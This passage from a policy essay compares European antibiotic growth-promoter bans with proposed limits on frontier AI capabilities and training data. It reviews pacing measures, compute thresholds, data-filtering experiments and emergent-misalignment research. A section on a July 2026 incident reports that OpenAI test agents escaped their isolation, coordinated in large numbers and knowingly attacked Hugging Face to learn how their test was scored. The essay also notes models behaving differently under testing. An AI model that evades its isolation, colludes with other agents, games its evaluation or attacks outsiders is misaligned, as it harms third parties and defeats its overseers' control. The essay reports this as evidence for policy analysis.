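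After the withdrawal, Danish farmers gave pigs more tetracycline, and tetracycline-resistant salmonella increased. Edqvist and Pedersen don't allow for this trade-off. Their table of positive and negative effects lists "None" as the benefit of growth promoters to human health, although the drugs suppressed gut diseases that farmers later treated with medicines doctors also use. A fair version of the rule adds this expected harm to C. Legislators could have foreseen it by 1997, because Sweden's commission had reported how many piglets were getting olaquindox on prescription a few years after the 1986 ban.

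Sunstein's objection defeats the slogan "better safe than sorry", but not a rule that counts the risks of banning as well as those of not banning. Marchant and Mossman's second complaint is harder to answer. They point out that no agreed version of the precautionary principle specifies how large or how uncertain a risk must be before the principle applies, or what evidence would let a product back on the market. The 1998 regulation, for example, ordered a review without fixing what result would end the bans. Marchant and Mossman also warn that each ban on weak evidence becomes a precedent for banning anything else. This is a reason to judge the growth-promoter decisions separately, because a precedent drawn from all of them would include the ones with the least evidence.

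### The case for acting early

The bans' defenders mainly argue that full proof would have taken too long. Edqvist's commission set out the research needed to measure the risk as a causal chain of 17 steps. It thought the work would take at least five to ten years, and that researchers would have to repeat it for every resistance gene and every drug, then keep the results up to date. The commission wrote that for policymakers, "failure to take action is not a neutral position", and asked whether the people who create the risk or the people exposed to it should bear the consequences of waiting.

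That is true, but a ban can also do harm, as it did when piglets died of diarrhoea in 1986. The stronger argument is that if regulators demand evidence on every step of the chain for every pair of gene and drug, they will in practice never act, whatever the danger. Edqvist and Pedersen add that until the 1990s there were few independent studies of side effects compared with the number that drug companies supported. Evidence of harm was therefore lacking partly because few people were looking for it.

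Regulators had options between acting on suspicion and waiting for all 17 steps, though. Some of the most useful findings came quickly once researchers looked for them. Danish researchers found VRE on farms and the government banned avoparcin within the same few months of 1995. In May 1996 SCAN, the EU's scientific committee on feed additives, decided that it needed more evidence against avoparcin, but said the EU should reconsider the drug at once if research showed that resistance could pass from animals to people. Committing in advance to reconsider makes waiting much safer, provided someone is doing the research.

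Two other arguments give the bans some support. The benefit of growth promoters was modest, so society risked little by giving them up. And the most feared harm was the loss of a reserve medicine, which doctors would notice only when the medicine failed. The strength of the second argument depends on whether resistance fades after farmers stop using a drug. In 1998 the evidence on this was mixed, so a reasonable estimate of u would have been somewhere in the middle, with a wide margin of error. Resistance in Danish chickens later declined quickly, but this should not count against people who couldn't have known it would.

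### Forty years of waiting in the United States

The United States tried the other approach. The FDA set up a task force after the Swann report, and in 1973 it required drug companies to show that their feed antibiotics were safe. The FDA's *Penicillin-Containing Premixes; Opportunity for Hearing* (1977) describes strict criteria, which included showing that a drug did not promote resistance to human medicines and did not make animals shed more salmonella. In 1976 the agency withdrew the approvals of companies that had not complied with the initial requirements.

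The companies' studies of penicillin did not settle the safety questions, and an advisory committee urged the FDA to withdraw approval for low-dose use immediately. The committee advised against changing the permitted uses of tetracyclines. The FDA proposed to end the use of penicillin in feed in August 1977 and, against the committee's advice, most low-dose uses of tetracyclines that October.

Formally, this was more precautionary than anything the EU did in the 1990s, because the burden of proof was on the manufacturers to show the drugs were safe. But the drugs were to stay on sale until the proceedings ended. Pig and poultry producers protested (Public Radio Tulsa, 2011), and before any hearing took place, Congress told the FDA to hold its proposals until there was more research.

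The FDA's *Withdrawal of Notices of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2011) gives the agency's own account of what that research produced:

- In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that existing data could neither prove nor disprove the danger. It wrote that the research needed to measure the risk had not been done and "may not be possible".
- A study that the FDA commissioned in 1984 from the health department in Seattle found that bacteria from patients and from supermarket poultry had similar patterns of resistance, including to tetracycline.
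- The Institute of Medicine, which the FDA asked for a review in 1987, found considerable indirect evidence of a hazard but no substantial body of direct evidence that would settle the question.

Congress had assumed that T in the formulas was a few years, but the academy soon warned that there might be no T. The time to decide on the available evidence was when the academy reported. Instead, the proposals remained pending for another 31 years, until the FDA withdrew them in December 2011. The FDA said that it still had safety concerns, but that reviewing old drugs one by one would take many years and it expected faster results from cooperating with manufacturers.

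The companies agreed to remove growth promotion from the approved uses of medically important antibiotics (those from classes that matter in human medicine). The change took effect in January 2017, when farmers also began to need a veterinarian's authorisation to use these drugs in feed or water. The FDA (2016) withdrew 15 approvals with effect from 31 December 2016, including one for virginiamycin. At least two of the 15 products had lasted for decades, since they have the same application numbers as penicillin products that the agency had proposed to ban in August 1977.

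Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to Farm Forward. They were then fairly stable. In 2023 farmers and their suppliers bought 6.1 million kg, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). That was 37 per cent below the 2015 peak, according to FDA (2024). In 2024 sales jumped by 16 per cent, which left them 27 per cent below the peak. The FDA cautions that sales are not the same as use and can change with disease and herd sizes. Higher meat production doesn't explain the jump, since it rose by less than 1 per cent, according to EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), an analysis by another campaign group.

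The changes also differed between animals. From 2016 to 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55 per cent for chickens, 17 per cent for cattle and 13 per cent for pigs, but rose by 14 per cent for turkeys. Farmers may still give these drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease. In June 2026 a coalition of 65 groups asked the FDA to end that too, according to CIDRAP's *Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms*. Europe also still allowed preventive use after its 2006 ban, and ended it, at least in law, in 2022.

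Comparing the United States with Europe can't show how many people died because of the American delay. The 1977 proposals concerned different drugs from the later European bans. Hospitals on the two sides also prescribed antibiotics differently, so VRE infections are a poor measure of the effect of growth promoters. The fall in sales in 2017 can't be attributed to the end of growth promotion alone, because veterinary control began at the same time.

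The American case is better evidence of how waiting works in practice. Four decades of waiting produced no estimate of the harm from growth promotion that could have settled the dispute. The legal burden of proof also mattered less than whether farmers could use the drugs while the dispute continued. Farmers in the United States could, while those in the EU could not after 1998, and both provisional arrangements lasted.

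### Sweden in 1986

On health grounds alone, the case for the Swedish ban was defensible but hardly compelling. Nobody had produced a higher estimate since the working group's "negligible" in 1977, and the government acknowledged in its bill "uncertainty on the long-term effects" of feeding these drugs continuously. In the rule, p could only be guessed, and there was no figure for H.

Sweden was right to act on what it knew. By 1984 the farmers who would lose the saving in feed had concluded that public trust was worth more to them. If the people who bear the cost of a ban expect to gain from it overall, even a small and uncertain health benefit is enough to justify it.

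It could have acted more carefully. The working group had also recorded that growth promoters prevented some diseases, so trouble in weaned piglets was foreseeable. Yet pig producers seem to have had no transition plan like the one for chicken producers.

### The EU from 1997 to 1999

The avoparcin ban was the best justified of the bans. There was good evidence for every step from avoparcin use on farms to healthy people carrying resistant bacteria, and the medicine at stake was a last resort for some patients. The ban cost almost nothing, because farmers could switch to other growth promoters that were still legal, and Danish farmers had agreed to stop using avoparcin before their government banned it.

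The weak point was s, the share of the harm that a ban would prevent, because the American epidemic had shown that hospitals could get VRE without avoparcin. If 50 deaths were at stake, a ban prevented only a tenth of the harm, and it cost a tenth of the full Danish figure, the break-even probability would be 23 per cent. On the evidence of 1997, it was reasonable to put the chance of harm higher than that.

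The four bans of December 1998 were a harder decision. Together the drugs made up most of the market, so farmers would soon run out of substitutes and feel closer to the full effect of losing growth promoters. But governments could judge that effect from Sweden's twelve years of experience, including the years when vets prescribed more antibiotics.

The ban on virginiamycin was justified on what was known, although it protected a medicine that doctors might need later rather than patients who were already in danger. The ban's cost was modest, and losing the medicine could have been serious.

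The case for banning tylosin and spiramycin because of present harm was, if anything, stronger. The EU had accepted both in 1975 against Swann's advice, and Edqvist and Pedersen think this was probably a major reason for the widespread macrolide resistance in *Campylobacter* from pigs. *Campylobacter* makes people ill directly, and doctors use macrolides to treat the cases that need an antibiotic, so resistance from farms could affect patients more directly than it could with enterococci.

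The ban on bacitracin was not justified on what was known. The evidence on it was thin, and with the other three drugs gone it would have been one of the few substitutes left. Waiting six months for the Commission's working group on resistance would have done very little harm, and Sweden's deadline was the only obstacle.

### The EU in 2006

The last ban, adopted in 2003, was not justified as a precaution against resistance. Monensin and salinomycin had no known cross-resistance with any human medicine, so p and H were very low. Poultry farmers could also keep using them against parasites, so s was low too.

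The avilamycin ban is harder to judge. After everninomycin failed, there was no medicine left to protect, but someone might later revive the class, and preserving that option had some value. The discovery of linked genes in Danish pigs also slightly raised the probability that any growth promoter would cause harm, though nobody had shown such a link for these four drugs.

The best argument for the 2006 ban was that it would cost little, as Swedish and Danish experience had shown. Legislators may end a practice for that reason, but the evidence of harm was so thin that a ban costing ten times as much would have been very hard to defend.

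## Limits on AI capabilities and training inputs, and the evidence behind them

The European bans on growth promoters were laws that took products off the market. The main laws on frontier AI, in the EU and California, only give developers extra duties once a model is large enough. As of December 2026, the measures that hold models back are companies' decisions about their own products. Most prohibitions are still proposals.

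Evidence of harm from AI can be sorted into the same grades as the evidence on antibiotics: experiment, mechanism and correlation. Much of the case for limiting AI rests on a fourth grade of evidence, forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

### Limits on what models can do

| Capability limit | Effect | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Forbids | Public call, October 2025 | Forecast |
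| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Delays general release | Voluntary, April 2026 | Experiment on ability, forecast of misuse |
| White House accord | Adds duties | Voluntary, September 2026 | Forecast |
| Postponed training run at Anthropic | Delays | Voluntary, at least six weeks | Forecast |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | Delays | Voluntary experiment at Anthropic | Forecast |
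| The same wait, set at 60 to 90 days | Delays | Proposed law | Forecast |
| Government power to block a dangerous model | Forbids case by case | Proposed law | Forecast |

The broadest proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. A government would also need to recognise a system that was close to superintelligence before anyone finished it, so it would have to turn the ban into a limit on something measurable.

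Anthropic, an American AI developer, set a much narrower limit in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so the company gave it only to selected organisations to use in securing their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had delayed public access to this level of ability by about two months. Tests had measured the ability directly, but the damage from an unrestricted release was a forecast.

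In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

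Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### How much time the delays buy

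The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put these measures into its model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The waiting periods in the table are assumed to apply to every new AI model.

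| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | not given |

Lifland's group calculated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its research. The waiting periods cause a longer delay because they slow every round of improvement, but researchers can still work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

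Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, because six weeks is a lot for one company to lose to its competitors but hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives if the competitors keep training. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Their estimate and Lifland's are not independent, because both depend on the same assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

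### Proposals for Congress and a voluntary accord

Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Three would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The fourth is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The fifth is to pace the development of frontier models. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

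Lifland supports the three duties and the blocking power, but expects disputes over when to use it because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He also wants research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Others have asked for less. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Such tools would make a limit possible without imposing one. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump,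 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### Forecasts of rapid progress

The strongest calls for capability limits rest on forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Until then, the member who expected the fastest progress had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

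The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Two years of progress at the historical rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, and eight months at 3 times. The estimate is good evidence that progress has accelerated but a poor guide to when anything dangerous will happen.

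Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. Besides rapid automated research, a takeover would require AI systems to pursue aims their developers did not intend, get around the people supervising them, and be able to do serious damage. Until 2026, most of the evidence for these steps came from experiments designed to look for them.

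### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including one it used only internally. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Many of these looked for a way to cheat, and in doing so discovered how to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work in isolation.

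METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days up to 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In the written reasoning that METR examined, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

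Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had unusual access during six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

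The break-in is much better evidence than a forecast because it happened, and the company attacked had no part in the test. It shows that frontier agents can get around their isolation, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outsider without instructions to do so. A takeover would require those steps, among others. But the agents were after a better test score, which is very different from wanting power. Nobody can calculate from one incident how often ordinary use would lead to something similar.

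A limit on public release would not have prevented the attack, because it took place during testing inside OpenAI. Only the capability limits above that cover a company's internal use of its models, such as the blocking power Amodei proposed, could have applied. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026).

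### Computing power as a trigger

| Training-input limit | Effect | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Adds duties | Law | Correlation of computing power with ability, forecast of harm |
| California threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Adds duties | Law | The same |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Forbids use above the cap | Proposal | Forecast |
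| Removal of dangerous biology texts | Forbids an input | Voluntary, at some companies | Experiment on knowledge, forecast of misuse |
| Controls on pathogen data | Forbids access without approval | Proposal | Mechanism |

The two legal thresholds do not restrict how much computing power a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act could lead to a ban on a particular model.

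California's law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The state cannot use the law to block a release.

A common rule of thumb shows what the thresholds measure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

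Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens would put the model just above the threshold, though it would be almost equally capable.

The argument for basing AI limits on computing power is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. This correlation weakens over time because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The evidence on how much harm greater capability would cause consists mostly of forecasts. These are a weak basis for prohibiting models above a certain size, but they may be enough to justify requiring developers to test them.

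### An experiment in leaving data out

The best experiment on a training-input limit comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether removing texts about facts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data could keep the model from learning those facts. The work focused particularly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining for a few hundred steps or fewer had undone previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

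The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms. This eliminated 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the suspect documents in the final stage and put some back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

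The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, whereas random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which a model could not compare the answers.

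On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then retrained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the earlier safeguards.

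Because the models differed only in their data, this is good causal evidence that the removed texts had supplied the knowledge. It has three main weaknesses as support for a limit:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. No safeguard in the study withstood retraining combined with a supplied text.
- The retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could easily do more. The researchers thought that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used had cost more than $200,000 to make along with its tests.
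- The outcome was a test score. The experiment could not show how much a model's knowledge would help someone make a weapon.

*DETER* (2026) later reported less encouraging results from filtering, using models of up to about one billion parameters and medicine as the stand-in subject. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, the largest filtered model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood about 3,000 times as much text. The two results are not directly comparable, because learning to predict medical prose may be much easier than learning to answer expert questions. But they show that how well filtering lasts depends heavily on the subject and the test.

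The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. Larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example, and they can sometimes infer a missing fact from scattered hints. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats both as open questions. Several frontier developers have said they filter harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed or how well this worked.

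### Pathogen data

Some AI models learn biology from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, not only from text, and can help to design proteins or predict what a mutation will do. BISI, citing the international report, says that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse. This is an assessment of what the tools could do, not a count of actual misuse.

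Some developers have already left out part of the data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In February 2026, researchers proposed a more general system in the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Most biological data would stay open, but only approved users could get the small part that would most help a model learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous.

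The evidence for this is mechanistic. A model trained on data that link mutations to transmissibility should get better at predicting transmissibility. The remaining steps, in which someone uses the prediction to make a pathogen and releases it, are a forecast. The proposal would work best for unpublished data, because a government cannot recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded.

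### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Training data can also change how a model behaves in areas the data do not cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

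OpenAI researchers extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. The copies trained on wrong answers in any subject became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

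The researchers also varied the share of bad data while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misbehaviour appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were flawed. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the models that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This is unusually good evidence of a mechanism, because they changed the suspected cause in both directions. They suggested that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training data, and that bad advice strengthens the malicious ones.

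Other experiments show that the effect depends on the conditions:

- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time in an open model with 7 billion parameters after training on wrong advice.
- *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six narrowly trained models of which only one showed a significant effect, at 18 per cent. The training data for these models included ordinary conversations, which apparently suppressed it.
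- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the malicious characters to web texts about villains and domination. Training on those texts did not reliably cause misbehaviour, but artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

A rule that removed stories about villains from training data would target a plausible source of the problem, but the last result gives little reason to expect it to work. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

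Wang and colleagues instead advise developers to check the data used near the end of training, which neither the EU nor California specifically requires. In their experiment, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, so a developer who noticed the problem could correct it easily. Noticing it is harder, because when only a small share of the data was bad, the toxic persona grew stronger while the models still passed the test.

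### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may impose measures that do not work and are hard to remove. One that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, with little time to respond once the evidence arrives.

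Testing models before release does not fully solve this. BISI notes that some models behave differently during tests, which makes the results less reliable. Experiments also tend to use models that are small or out of date. By the rule of thumb above, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 440 times fewer than the EU threshold. The largest models in *DETER* were smaller still. The OpenAI experiments used a frontier company's own model, but better models have since replaced it.

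Rules that require model testing and incident reporting ease the dilemma, because they produce evidence while leaving the larger decision open. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the events, but only because OpenAI had invited the investigators in. Experiments at the frontier are harder to arrange, because repeating the filtering experiment would require a company to train its largest model twice, with and without the suspect texts. Only a few companies could afford to do that, and no law requires them to.

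## Whether AI is similar enough to the antibiotic case

Nobody seems to have published an argument for limiting AI based on the European bans on growth promoters. The comparison below is therefore new. It tests the third premise, that frontier AI resembles growth promoters in the respects that made the bans right.

Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, came closest by comparing early efforts against antibiotic resistance with efforts against AI risk. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Two years later the British government consulted him and three other scientists, and all four agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous. AI researchers were more divided, with 18 per cent of machine learning experts in a 2022 survey calling the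 alignment problem unreal or unimportant. Stewart also thought that scientists could learn faster about resistance than about AI risk, because they could grow bacteria in a laboratory but could not experiment on a superhuman AI. That difference has since narrowed, as METR's study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows.

Stewart discusses animal feed in Britain and the United States but not the Swedish or EU bans. Britain allowed penicillin in feed in 1953, and the Swann committee proposed a partial ban 16 years later. Stewart thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst, because resistance built up slowly. A 16-year delay would be much riskier with AI, since no company had a large language model 16 years ago.

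*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, uses a different precedent from farming, the regulation of lead in food. Small amounts of lead, unnoticeable in any one meal, can slowly damage mental health, and regulation now prevents this. Lead is an easy case because it does nothing useful in food, so growth promoters, which benefited farmers, are a better test.

### Nine points of comparison

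The table compares growth promoters with one limit of each kind. The training-input limit requires developers to filter dangerous biology out of training data. The capability limit is a general halt on models above some level of ability.

| Question | Growth promoters | Filtering biology | General halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the risky use go while the valuable use stays? | Mostly: vets could still treat sick animals | Partly: general knowledge survives, some useful biology does not | No: the same abilities do good and harm |
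| How large is the lost benefit? | About 1% of the cost of a Danish pig | Under 1% of computing power, plus some lost usefulness | Possibly enormous |
| Is the mechanism known? | Early steps by experiment, later ones by inference | From text to knowledge, but not from knowledge to weapon | A few steps seen in real agents, the rest forecast |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, though resistance sometimes lingered | No: nobody can recall published weights or reverse an epidemic | Perhaps never |
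| What replaces the restricted thing? | Better housing, zinc oxide, prescribed drugs | Texts in prompts, retraining, other developers' models | Rivals' models, or better use of existing ones |
| Can researchers measure the effect? | In animals, but hardly in patients | In test scores, but not in attacks prevented | In delay, by modelling, but not in disasters prevented |
| Do the users support it? | Swedish and Danish farmers did | Several developers say they already filter | Some staff and executives want a slower pace |
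| Can one country or company act alone? | Yes, at a small cost | Yes, but unfiltered models elsewhere weaken the effect | Yes, but with little effect on the risk |
| Can the limit end later? | Legally yes, but no banned drug returned | Yes, by training on the missing texts | Yes, but progress might then jump |

The bans cost little largely because farmers could stop one use of antibiotics and keep another. *Tackling antimicrobial resistance in the food and livestock sector* calls growth promotion clearly non-therapeutic but places preventive use between therapeutic and non-therapeutic. Swedish vets went on prescribing virginiamycin preventively at the old dose. Some biological knowledge similarly falls between dangerous and harmless. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models did little better than chance on biology questions that experts had chosen as harmless,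 so the filter had removed some ordinary specialist knowledge along with anything dangerous.

A general halt cannot separate abilities in this way, because a model that finds flaws in software can help anyone who uses it. Anthropic instead restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which was more like requiring a veterinary prescription than imposing a ban.

The benefits given up also differ greatly in size between the two cases. *Challenges to Tackling Antimicrobial Resistance* (2020) reports that farmers can use fewer antibiotics without losing income or harming their animals. Nobody can promise that AI could be limited with so little loss. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance*, a report by the Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind, calls for more AI research on resistance, so a halt to AI development could delay the kind of medicines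 the feed bans were meant to protect. Limits on biological data could also delay them. GARDP (2026), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, notes that a shortage of good biological data already holds back AI models for drug discovery. However, the proposal to control pathogen data would affect only a small part of that data.

The availability of substitutes affects the politics of a ban as well as its cost. In an online discussion of past bans, *What does it take to ban a thing*, a commenter points out that governments banned CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, only after industry had found an alternative. Sweden's chicken producers used a transition period to find an alternative to the antibiotics, but its pig producers had none and lost piglets. An AI developer that filters biology texts out of its training data can still serve nearly all its customers, but the only substitute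 for a more capable model is another developer's model.

The antibiotic bans affected two industries with different attitudes. Farmers, who bought growth promoters, could give them up for the sake of public trust, but the drug companies that made them fought the bans. According to BioCentury's *An ounce of precaution* (1998), four manufacturers argued that there was no scientific evidence of harm to people, and 12 of the 15 EU ministers backed the ban anyway. An AI developer both makes the product and uses the training inputs, so a limit on either affects the same company. Amodei and many employees of frontier companies want a slower pace or the means to achieve one, but their companies are still competing. The Swedish farmers' federation asked for a law that would bind all its members at once.

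The EU can also impose rules on foreign farmers who sell in its market. Animal Law Europe's *Research Note 4* explains that the 2022 rules require importers to comply with the growth-promoter ban. The EU could likewise bar AI models that break its rules. But Brazilian chicken mostly has to reach European shops before it can affect Europeans, while a model running in another country can attack a European company even if no one in Europe has bought it.

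Lifting a ban on a growth promoter would roughly restore the situation before the ban, but AI development might not resume where it stopped. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry that chips and other inputs could keep improving during a pause, so that progress would jump when the pause ended. Such a jump would undo part of the delay. A halt that also limited the stock of chips would avoid some of this, but it would cost more.

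Filtering thus resembles the feed bans because it costs little, its mechanism is partly known, and most valuable uses survive. A general halt resembles them mainly because nobody could prove afterwards that it had saved anyone.

### Filtering dangerous biology

If the EU required developers of frontier models to remove texts from their training data that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, the test the court applied to Pfizer would require scientific data to support the risk. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows that models gain knowledge from such texts and lack it when the texts are removed. How a model's knowledge would lead to a weapon is uncertain. But the court upheld the virginiamycin ban when the step from animal bacteria to a sick patient was also uncertain, so this evidence would probably be enough.

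The EU would also have to get expert advice. The international AI safety report gives filtering qualified support, which is more than SCAN gave the virginiamycin ban. Lawmakers would still have to explain why they accepted the drawbacks the report lists.

Proportionality is harder to show for AI than it was for antibiotics. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, it can monitor users and block dangerous answers, which may be less burdensome than filtering the training data. The company loses those controls once anyone can download and retrain the model. A rule requiring filtering is therefore much easier to defend if it covers only open-weight models than if it covers all frontier models.

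The decision rule, p × H × s > C, gives a rough idea of how likely the harm has to be. These figures are assumptions:

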